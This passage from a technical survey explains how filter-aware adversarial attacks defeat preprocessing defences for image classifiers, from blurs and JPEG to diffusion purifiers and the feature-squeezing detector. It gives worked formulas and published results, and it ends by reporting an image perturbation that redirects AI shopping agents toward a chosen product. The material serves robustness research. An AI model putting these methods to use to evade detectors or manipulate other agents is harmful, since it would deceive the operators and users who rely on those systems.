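| L-BFGS | minimise c‖r‖₂ + loss(H(x + r), l) |

The extra work is small, since each gradient needs only one more pass forward and back through the filter.

### The 3×3 mean filter again

The linear classifier from the earlier examples has an image margin of 2, and FGSM has an effect of 10 on it without a filter. Its gradient points along w everywhere, so filter-aware FGSM uses r = ε·sign(Hᵀw). The effect after filtering is ε·Σ|(Hᵀw)ᵢ|, the most that any perturbation within the budget can achieve. The table compares the two versions of FGSM for four weight patterns.

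| Pattern of weights | Unaware, after filter | Aware, after filter | Aware, if there is no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random signs | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| One-pixel stripes | −3.3 | 3.3 | −10 |
| Checkerboard | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |

With random signs, each entry of Hᵀw is the average of nine weights. The sum of nine random signs has an average magnitude of 2.46, and dividing by 9 gives 0.27, so the effect is 2.7, which exceeds the margin. The attack that failed with an effect of 1.1 now succeeds with the same budget. With stripes, the filter reverses the pattern, so the attacker reverses the perturbation in advance.

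Knowing the filter doesn't help an attacker against the checkerboard weights, because no perturbation can reduce the margin by more than 1.1. That limit protects the classifier if the margin stays at 2, but the filter also removes most of the checkerboard pattern from the picture. If the whole margin came from that pattern, it would shrink to about 0.2 and the attack would succeed.

BIM gives the same perturbation as FGSM on a linear classifier. With random signs, BIM computed without the filter therefore has an effect of 1.1 after filtering, whether it takes 20 steps or 1,000, while a single step computed through the filter reaches 2.7. Real networks are nonlinear, so an attacker who knows the filter will usually want to take several steps and compute each one through the filter.

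For minimum-norm attacks on the random-sign classifier, the shortest perturbation that works through the filter is three times as long as the shortest one that works without it. An attacker who ignores the filter and enlarges the original perturbation has to make it nine times as long.

### Attacks on an autoencoder, a blur and a median filter

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it, to turn attacked digits back into clean ones. When the attacks were computed on the classifier alone, the autoencoder cut the convolutional network's error rate on attacked digits from 100% to 2.6%. Gu and Rigazio then joined the autoencoder to the classifier and ran their version of L-BFGS on the pair. The table gives the average distortion needed to cause a misclassification.

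| Classifier | Alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The autoencoder defence made every network easier to fool for an attacker who knew about it. Gu and Rigazio suggest that the autoencoder had more blind spots because its training ignored the classification task. They report the same weakness for a standard denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove random noise instead of attacks, but give no distortion figures for it.

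Blurring with a mean filter is safer than using an autoencoder in one respect, because the filter doesn't increase the L2 size of a perturbation. An autoencoder is a neural network and can turn a small change in its input into a larger change in its output. However, a mean filter can still make the system easier to fool by reducing the classifier's margin on the clean image.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested a 3×3 mean blur. This blur is equivalent to a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so they attacked F(blur(x)) as a slightly deeper network. The attack needed no more distortion on average than it did without the blur. Attacks computed without the filter had needed about three times the distortion to get past the same blur. This suggests that the blur protected the network only from attackers who didn't know about it.

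The attacker does better here than in the random-sign example, where even a filter-aware attack needs three times the distortion. The test was probably on handwritten digits, because the average distortion for unfiltered attacks matches the paper's MNIST baseline. Pen strokes are several pixels wide, and a network trained on them may respond to coarser patterns than a classifier with random weights does. Blurring may also have lowered the margins.

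He and colleagues did the same with median filters. These have no fixed matrix H, but the chain rule still applies. When a single neighbour supplies the median, the output pixel copies that neighbour, so the gradient passes back only to it. The attacker must identify that neighbour again at each step. He and colleagues put the filter inside the model and ran the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack on images from a random sample of 100 per dataset. The attack fooled the filtered classifier on every image they tried.

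| Dataset | Median filter | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 1.38 |
| MNIST | 2×2 | 1.57 |
| MNIST | 3×3 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | 5×5 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 0.205 |

With so few images, the small differences mean little, but the 5×5 filter more than halved the distortion needed. A window that wide probably erases parts of the strokes, which leaves many digits close to the decision boundary before the attack begins.

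### FAdeML

Khalid and colleagues proposed the filter-aware attack FAdeML in the same traffic-sign study that tested L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM on inputs passed through averaging filters.

1. Choose an image x to attack, a sample image of the target class, and an existing attack such as FGSM.
2. Compare the classifier's five highest probabilities for the two images, without the filter.
3. Compute noise n with the chosen attack and add it to the image, scaled by a factor η that keeps it faint: x* = x + ηn.
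4. Classify x* with and without the filter, and compute the cost, which is the same top-five measure as in the study's filtering tests.
5. Update the image with the formula below, and repeat from step 4.

x* = x + η·(n + δn/δcost)

The update rule is hard to interpret. An ordinary gradient method would use the derivative of the cost with respect to the noise. The printed formula inverts this derivative, so a pixel that hardly affects the cost would receive a very large change. This may be a misprint, but the paper gives no other formula for the update and no derivative of the filter.

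The cost function is zero whenever filtering leaves the probabilities unchanged, which can happen even with a clean image that the classifier labels correctly before and after filtering. It therefore can't push an image towards the target class, so the underlying attack has to do that. The loss on f(H(x)) avoids this problem because it directly measures how close the filtered image is to the attacker's goal.

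Khalid and colleagues report that the FAdeML versions of all three attacks still caused misclassification behind the averaging filters, with slightly lower confidence. They show this in charts for the five traffic-sign scenarios and give no success rates in the text. Their account of the side effects is inconsistent, because they say in the introduction that the network's overall accuracy does not change, but in the caption to the results they describe the effect on top-5 accuracy as relatively high.

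They also describe FAdeML as the first work to exploit noise filtering explicitly as part of an attack, but the earlier experiments contradict this. Four years before, Gu and Rigazio had attacked a preprocessing network and its classifier together, and had noted that the method also works for blurring. In 2015, Luo and colleagues computed perturbations on cropped and resized images. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked a network through a 3×3 average, nearly the same filter as in the traffic-sign study, and He and colleagues attacked networks through median filters.

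A narrower claim might hold, for example that FAdeML was the first filter-aware method tested with these three attacks on traffic signs. FAdeML also doesn't "exploit" the filter in the sense of gaining something from it instead of overcoming it, since its confidence falls when the filter is present.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' method, feature squeezing, detects attacked images by classifying each image before and after simple filters such as rounding and median smoothing. The score for each filter is the L1 distance between the two lists of class probabilities, which is at most 2. If a two-class network gives (0.9, 0.1) before filtering and (0.2, 0.8) afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score. It flags images that score above a threshold, chosen so that it wrongly flags about 5% of clean images.

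Against filter-unaware attacks, the best combinations of filters caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. They did worst on colour images against the two simplest attacks. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Attack | Average L2 change | Right label after 2×2 median | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3.01 | 22% | 43% |
| BIM | 1.41 | 28% | 64% |
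| Carlini–Wagner L2, next class | 0.67 | 81% | 92% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, least-likely class | 1.03 | 84% | 100% |

Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM escape detection more often because their perturbations are larger. FGSM also had twice BIM's perturbation budget here (0.008 against 0.004 on the 0 to 1 scale), so the table doesn't show which of the two is harder to detect at equal budgets.

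To evade this detector, an image has to fool the classifier both with and without the filter. In the linear example, the filter-aware perturbation for striped weights would fail because it works only after filtering, so the two labels would differ. The perturbation for weights with random signs has an effect of 2.7 with or without the filter, so it would be more likely to evade detection.

He et al. attacked the plain and median-filtered classifiers together, using the gradients of both. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they left the rounding filter out of the gradient calculation and checked its output separately. The attack evaded an early version of the detector on every image. It needed an average L2 change of 4.76 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, about three times as much as with no defence.

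Xu and colleagues ran this attack on their own MNIST network with a much stricter threshold. Its success rate fell to 68% when untargeted, 44% when targeting the next class and 24% when targeting the least likely class. They objected that many of the digits were unrecognisable, and when they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, success fell to 1% or less. This is weak evidence of robustness at that limit, because the attack minimised L2 size and typically changed some pixels by 0.8 or more, so clipping removed much of the change it relied on. An attack that searched within the 0.3 limit from the start might have done better.

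### Getting past the detector with more strength

An attacker can also ignore the filters and make the perturbation stronger. Xu and colleagues note that Osadchy and colleagues had already proposed this against rounding and median filters. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018), Sharma and Chen tested it on the full detector with Xu and colleagues' networks and thresholds. Sharma and Chen's attacks included EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack, and a ten-step BIM. The table shows untargeted results on 100 images per dataset, with ε on the 0 to 1 scale.

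| Dataset | Attack | Strength | Success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | κ = 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | κ = 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| MNIST | EAD | κ = 10 | 24% | 2.29 |
| MNIST | EAD | κ = 40 | 97% | 3.80 |
| MNIST | BIM | ε = 0.9 | 100% | 10.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | κ = 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | κ = 70 | 100% | 2.83 |
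| CIFAR-10 | BIM | ε = 0.07 | 100% | 1.83 |

Xu and colleagues had tested the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 10, and BIM at budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10. The high detection rates therefore depended partly on the attack strengths they chose. The distortion needed for a stronger attack varies a lot between datasets. On MNIST, BIM had to change pixels by up to 0.9, almost from black to white, and the distortion was obvious. On CIFAR-10, it needed a change of about 18 levels out of 255, which Sharma and Chen describe as minimal visual distortion.

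On MNIST, EAD evaded the detector with a smaller average change than the filter-aware attack by He and colleagues. The networks and thresholds were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But against the same system, a perfect filter-aware search would never produce a larger perturbation than an unaware one, because it could return the same image. An actual search benefits from knowing about a filter only as far as it can use that knowledge, and the search by He and colleagues had no gradient for the rounding step.

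### Smoothing the gradient without knowing the filter

An attacker who only suspects that inputs are blurred can guess a blur. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) developed such a method for a different reason in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. They wanted perturbations that depended less on exactly which parts of the image the source network relied on, so they aimed to raise the average loss over many slightly shifted copies of the image.

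Shifting by up to seven pixels in each direction gives 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. Convolutional networks respond in almost the same way to slightly shifted images, so Dong and colleagues assumed that every copy has the same gradient. Averaging the shifted gradients is then the same as blurring a single gradient with a kernel W:

r = ε·sign(W ∗ ∇J(x))

The symbol ∗ stands for this blurring. If W is a uniform 3×3 kernel, the formula matches filter-aware FGSM for a 3×3 mean filter, except that the attacker computes the gradient at x instead of Hx. On a linear classifier the two formulas are identical, so an attacker who guessed the right blur would get the full 2.7 in the random-sign example. The same change works for BIM, with the blur applied at every step.

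Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3, using ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and a 15×15 Gaussian kernel. The table gives the error rates these perturbations caused in defended networks.

| Defence | FGSM | FGSM with smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 19.9% | 25.5% |
| Total variation minimisation | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Trained denoiser | 2.1% | 18.4% |
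| Adversarially trained Inception v3, no filter | 15.6% | 28.2% |

Smoothing the perturbation helped against all the defenses, but least against JPEG, which is not a simple low-pass filter. It also helped against a network with no filter, so surviving a blur can't be its only benefit. Yin and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks tend to be vulnerable to coarser perturbations, so smoother ones work better against them even without a filter.

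The strongest version combined smoothing with momentum, random resizing and gradients from four source networks. It fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average, compared with about 62% without smoothing. Smoothing raised its success rate against JPEG only from 82.5% to 83.4%.

### Perturbations that need the filter

Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, make the effect of a perturbation depend on which transformation the image goes through. Let T(x; θ) be a transformation with a setting θ, such as the width of a blur. The attacker chooses several settings θᵢ and a label yᵢ for each, then looks for a single perturbation that produces all of them:

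minimise Σᵢ loss( f(T(x + r; θᵢ)), yᵢ ) with no pixel value changed by more than ε

The gradient again comes from applying the chain rule back through the network and the transformation. One of the labels can be the true one, as in an example where the classifier labels the uncompressed image correctly but gives two different wrong labels after JPEG compression at quality 80 and quality 20.

The linear classifier helps explain why this is possible. The perturbation's effect is w·r without the filter and (Hᵀw)·r with it. Unless w and Hᵀw point along the same line, the attacker can choose the two effects separately, and an image with 150,528 pixel values lets the attacker set many more such conditions. The striped weights show a simpler way for a filter to act as a trigger. For these weights, the filter-aware perturbation has an effect of −10 without the blur, which makes the right answer more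 certain, and 3.3 with it.

Tan and colleagues tested sets of three settings, each with its own randomly chosen target class, on 1,000 images with ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The blur used a 5×5 kernel with standard deviations of about 0.5, 1.5 and 3 pixels. A ResNet-50 gave the target label at least 98.9% of the time at every blur width. For one of the vision transformers, the success rate fell from 91.7% at the narrowest blur to 53.8% at the widest.

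These classifier tests measured whether each transformation produced its own wrong label. Tan and colleagues also show a few example pictures in which the untransformed image looks harmless to a classifier, but they measured this case only for object detectors. In one test, the perturbation was meant to hide objects only when the image was enlarged to between 2 and 2.5 times its size. It hid 95% of objects from the detector YOLOv3 in that range, while YOLOv3 still found 99% of them at other sizes. Against DETR, a transformer-based detector, it hid 54% of objects in that range, and DETR found 77% at other sizes.

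A system that checks only the original image would miss this kind of attack. Feature squeezing might catch it, since it compares the classifier's predictions on the original and filtered images, but only if one of its filters triggers the perturbation.

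## Filters that are random, learned or hard to differentiate

An attacker can defeat a known blur by passing the gradient back through it. Other filters make this harder. JPEG compression rounds values, a random crop changes with every use, and some learned filters run the image through a network hundreds of times. Guo and colleagues wrote that a defensive filter should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random, so that the system is hard to attack even for someone who knows both the filter and the classifier.

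But a bad gradient only makes harmful perturbations harder to find. If they still exist, an attacker with a better search method can find them.

### Zero, noisy and misleading gradients

Suppose a block of pixels contains 37 units of some JPEG pattern, and the quality setting rounds that amount to a multiple of 16. JPEG stores 32. It still stores 32 if the attacker raises the amount to 38 or 39, but at 40 the stored value jumps to 48. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. In this simplest form of gradient masking, the chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by zero, so FGSM and BIM have no direction to follow, even though raising the amount from 37 to 41 changes what the classifier receives by 16 units.

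Random filters give a different gradient each time. For the linear classifier with random-sign weights from the earlier examples, FGSM has an effect of 10 and the image's margin is 2. Suppose the filter shifts the image by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically, with all nine positions equally likely. A perturbation computed for one position has an effect of 10 there, but its effect is close to zero at the other eight because the weights there have unrelated signs, so it fools the classifier about one time in nine.

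A long learned filter can spoil the gradient even if every step is smooth, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. Over 50 steps, multiplying the gradient by 0.8 each time leaves only about 0.001% of it, while multiplying by 1.2 makes it about 9,000 times larger. Real filters shrink the gradient in some directions and stretch it in others, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of any change large enough to matter.

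Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call these three problems shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients. They list several signs that a system may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without the system's gradients does better than one that uses them.
- Some images resist even when the perturbation can be as large as the attacker likes.
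- Random search finds harmful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one suggests gradient masking only if both attacks use the gradient of the whole system. In Kurakin and colleagues' photograph experiment, FGSM images still fooled the classifier more often than BIM images did, but neither attack took printing into account, so the result isn't evidence of masking.

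### A stand-in for the filter

Rounding has a slope of zero at almost every point, but over a longer distance its output rises as fast as its input. In the JPEG example, raising the amount from 37 to 101 raises the stored value from 32 to 96, an increase of 64 in both. An attacker can therefore ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter H forwards, to get the image that the classifier actually receives, and uses a smooth stand-in G on the way back:

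g = (∂G/∂x)ᵀ ∇J(H(x))

If the filter changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in is G(x) = x. Its derivative is 1, which leaves g = ∇J(H(x)). A BIM step then becomes

x ← Clip( x + α·sign(∇J(H(x))) )

This differs from the filter-unaware attack only in that the attacker computes the gradient at the filtered image instead of the unfiltered one. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass has to use the real filter. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

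A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so this simplest stand-in works no better than ignoring the filter. The attacker should use the true gradient whenever it's available and informative.

The stand-in also has to resemble the filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several filters on clean images and finds that mean filtering, Gaussian blur and JPEG mostly preserve the picture's structure. Diffusion purifiers, which rebuild the picture with a generative network, change it much more. According to the paper, this is why the simple stand-in works fairly well for the first three filters but poorly for diffusion purifiers.

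### Averaging over random draws

For a random filter, the attacker can aim to raise the average loss over everything the filter might do. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws m random versions of the filter, t₁ to tₘ, and computes

g = (1/m)·Σ ∇ₓJ(tₖ(x))

In the example with nine positions, averaging all nine gradients blurs the gradient with a 3×3 kernel, as in Dong and colleagues' method. The resulting perturbation has an effect of about 2.7 at every position, as filter-aware FGSM did against the mean filter. This exceeds the margin of 2, so the attack works every time instead of one time in nine. If the filter is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can use a stand-in for each draw and average the results.

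The method comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who named it Expectation over Transformation (EOT). They wanted perturbations that would survive changes of viewpoint and lighting. Their attack maximises

average of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ·distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

where x′ is the altered image, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises visible changes. The distance is the one between the transformed images, because those are what the classifier sees. They measured it in a colour space designed to match human perception.

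One study attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, each given a random target class, and tested every adversarial image under 1,000 random combinations of rescaling, rotation, shifting, brightness changes and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same transformations, it classified the original images correctly 70% of the time. Wider ranges of transformations generally required larger perturbations, so a random filter may still force an attacker to change the image more.

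Wu and colleagues' variance-reduced attack uses nearly the same average, but over noise that the attacker adds to improve transfer.

### The input-transformation defences retested

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these remedies to nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits the defenders had set. The table gives accuracy under attack for four defences that process the image before classification.

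| Defence | Images | Defenders' own test | Retest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest filters | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | stand-in and averaging |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | averaging |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | stand-in |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | stand-in |

Guo and colleagues had attributed the strength of total variation minimisation and image quilting to their randomness and lack of a gradient. An attack designed for those two properties defeated both filters. It used the smallest perturbation that Guo and colleagues had considered, an L2 change of 1% of the image's norm, and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen class on every image. Averaging alone was enough to defeat random cropping, and the simple stand-in alone was enough to defeat JPEG and bit-depth reduction.

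Random resizing and padding enlarges the picture to one of 32 sizes, then places it at random within a 331×331 frame, which gives about 12,500 possible arrangements. Its inventors had tested an attack on a small fixed set of these and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. But an attacker can get a good estimate of the average over all arrangements from a few fresh draws at each step. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten draws out of ten.

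PixelDefend uses a generative network to make the image more probable. Its inventors thought an attack through the whole process would be impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation. The stand-in avoids both problems because it never passes a gradient through the generative network.

One defence, Defense-GAN, partly withstood the stand-in attack, which succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits. Defense-GAN replaces each digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the network could itself produce adversarial digits, which would pass through unchanged if the defence always found the closest image. In practice the search is imperfect, and it altered some of these digits enough to make the attack fail.

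### Fifty passes of JPEG

Fifty passes of JPEG might remove more of a perturbation than one. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* reported that repeated compression strengthened the defence. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues retested their own finding using PGD at ε = 8/255, with a smooth version of JPEG for the gradient. They separately varied the number of passes in the defence and in the attacker's calculation.

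| Passes in the defence | Passes in the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.1% |
| none | 25 | 78.9% |

Accuracy on clean images with 50 passes was 69.9%. An attack computed through all 50 passes barely lowered it, but one computed through a single pass defeated the same defence. The last row is the clearest sign of masking, because the network had no filter and the attack still failed when it was computed through 25 passes of JPEG. The long calculation ruined the gradient, and the extra compression gave almost no protection. That makes sense for JPEG, because the first pass does most of the rounding and leaves little for later passes at the same quality.

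In this test, the exact calculation was the worst of those tried on the 50-pass defence, so a filter-aware attack should not always imitate the system as exactly as possible.

### Compression that invents detail

Learned compression replaces JPEG's fixed patterns with a trained network. Some models are trained for low distortion, meaning that the output stays close to the original pixels. Others are trained for realism and fill in plausible detail. If compression discards the texture of leaves on a tree, a model trained for realism generates new texture that looks natural but doesn't match the original.

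Räber and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 behind several compression models on the ImageNet validation set. Hyperprior is designed for low distortion, HiFiC is its more realistic counterpart, and CRDR has adjustable realism. The table shows accuracy at ε = 4/255. The trained stand-in is a separate network that learned to imitate the compression model.

| Filter | Clean | Filter ignored | Gradient through filter | Simple stand-in | Trained stand-in |
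|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |

Hyperprior would look almost invulnerable if tested only with its own gradient. Several of the warning signs are present. The attack that ignored the filter did much better than the one that used the filter's gradient, and raising the budget to 16/255 barely helped the second attack. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the results hardly changed.

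On the realistic models HiFiC and CRDR, however, the gradient through the filter is the best of the four attacks at this budget, ahead of both stand-ins. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives genuine protection, because realistic output stays close to the natural images the classifier was trained on, and the detail the models generate obscures the perturbation.

The effect does seem to be real, but the main results overstate its size. Most of the attacks took only ten steps. Räber and colleagues ran longer attacks on 5,000 images, again at ε = 4/255:

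| Steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

After a 400-step attack, the high-realism setting keeps about 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting about 17%. The high-realism setting still has an advantage after allowing for the difference in clean accuracy, but most of the robustness is gone. At 8/255, the same attack leaves 6.5% and 1.5%, respectively.

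Some gradient masking also remains. Räber and colleagues found that the loss around attacked images was about six times rougher with either CRDR setting than with the classifier alone. They argue that realism isn't the cause, because the roughness was the same for both settings. But an attacker could do slightly better against the most realistic setting by computing gradients through a less realistic one, which lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 23.9% to 21.2%. At 16/255, the attack using the trained stand-in was more effective than the one using the true gradient, but it ran for 100 steps, so part of its success may come from the longer search.

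### Diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the image to mask a small perturbation, then uses a generative network to remove the noise in many small steps. The result should be a clean picture of the same object. The process is random and learned, and its length makes it hard to differentiate.

Memory was the main obstacle to testing diffusion-based purification properly. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which can take more memory than a graphics processor has. DiffPure, a purifier from 2022, was tested with an approximate gradient that needs less memory, and kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites later work that found such figures too high, including a new estimate of 45.8%.

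*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes a way to compute the exact gradient with less memory. The forward pass saves only the image after each step and the random noise used. The backward pass reloads one saved image at a time, recomputes that step and applies the chain rule to it. GPU memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps, but the running time roughly doubles.

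They attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of PGD, averaging over 20 draws at each step. They also tested an energy-based purifier, which adjusts an image over 1,500 noisy steps using a network's score of how natural it looks. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean | Stand-in gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
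| Discrete diffusion | 90.8% | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |

Attacks using the substitute gradient that broke the defences of 2018 make these purifiers look much more robust than they are. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks using the exact gradient cut accuracy to 22% for a ResNet-50 and 34% for a wider network, compared with the 41% and 44% originally reported for DiffPure. Those two tests used only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

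Diffusion purification still keeps more accuracy than any of the simple filters in this section did under comparable attacks. An undefended network's accuracy would be close to zero at these budgets. Attacks using the exact gradient removed a large part of the claimed protection, but far from all of it.

Randomness can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. A tester who purifies the image 20 times and counts any error as a success for the attacker has an 88% chance of recording a success. Du and colleagues instead save the final attacked image, purify it 50 times and average the classifier's outputs. When they retested an earlier attack, DiffAttack, this way, they measured 61.6% accuracy against it, whereas its inventors had reported 46.9%.

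In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues attacked a purifier on 64 images that it had classified correctly. Average accuracy over the second half of the attack was 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these tests.

Recent evaluations also differ in the gradients they use. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *NADD* (2026) also averages over 20 draws but approximates the purifier with a version that takes fewer, longer steps. Purifier accuracies from different papers therefore can't be compared directly.

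### Noise combined with a bilateral filter

A much cheaper random filter adds noise and then smooths it. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, robustness, use a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but gives more weight to those with similar values. A pixel of 100 beside neighbours of 104 and 200 mixes mostly with the 104, so edges stay sharp. The weight of neighbour q in the new value of pixel p is proportional to

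exp(−‖p − q‖²/2σₛ²) · exp(−(I(p) − I(q))²/2σᵣ²)

where the first factor depends on distance and the second on the difference in brightness or colour.

The geometric argument for combining a filter with noise is that each can work where the other fails. It assumes that the harmful images around a clean picture fill a fixed volume. If they form a thin thread that comes close to the picture, a filter can't pull the attacked image back far enough, but noise will probably knock it off the thread. If they form a thick ball further away, noise leaves the image inside the ball, but the filter can pull it out. The argument also assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them, which no real filter does.

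Stalder and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with each filter in place. The noise had a standard deviation of about 46 levels out of 255, far more than the attack budget of about 8 levels. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under three L∞ attacks.

| Filter | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps, one draw | PGD, 50 steps, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
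| Bilateral | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

In the third column of attacks, the bilateral filter alone adds 1 percentage point and noise alone adds about 12, while the two together add almost 19. The combination gained more than the sum of the separate gains in four of the five attacks tested on CIFAR-10, but not on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where noise alone did about as well as the combination.

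The attacks were apparently filter-aware, since the filter is built into the attacked network as a layer, but they averaged over very few draws. The combined filter's accuracy fell from 36.5% under the shorter attack with one draw to 18.9% under the longer attack with two. An adversarially trained network without noise also lost 8 points, so some of that drop comes from the extra steps. With 20 draws, as in the diffusion tests, accuracy might well fall further. The more-than-additive gain could also shrink, because it may partly reflect how hard the combined system is to attack with a noisy gradient.

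Stalder and colleagues suspect some masking themselves. They designed an attack that computes the gradient through the bilateral filter without the noise, reasoning that the noise averages to zero. Ignoring the noise would be exact for a linear filter, but it is an approximation here because a bilateral filter's weights depend on the pixel values. Under this attack, the filter's large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared, although a smaller gain remained.

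They also added the filter to large networks during adversarial training. Their best network reached 74.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.7% for the previous record holder, but fell to 73.0% under the version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. The previous record holder has no randomness to average over, so the fairer comparison is between 73.0% and 73.7%, and the new network does not beat the record. It is still about half the size and used a tenth as much synthetic data.

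### Cost, secrecy and training

Defenders can point out that a successful attack still takes a lot of computation. In the small diffusion test in *Keep It Real*, one high-end graphics processor could attack about 16 images a day. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a system isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right if the question is whether harmful perturbations exist. The extra computation does matter to an operator worried about someone altering thousands of pictures, but it offers little protection if one picture is enough. The defender also has to spend time filtering every image, including the harmless ones. One diffusion purifier took over an hour to process 100 pictures, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

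A second reply is that a real attacker may not know the filter. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that image quilting may be a stronger defence against an attacker who doesn't know the details of the process. But an attacker can average over a range of plausible filters without knowing which one the system uses. In 2017, Athalye and colleagues used the same approach on physical objects, for which they couldn't describe the camera and lighting exactly. They averaged over a guessed distribution of these conditions and 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

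Newer attacks on AI agents face similar uncertainty. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered a product photo by at most 8/255, without controlling where the product appeared on a shopping page or which products were beside it. Agents that read the page as a picture chose that product 83.7% of the time on average, up from 20% before the change.

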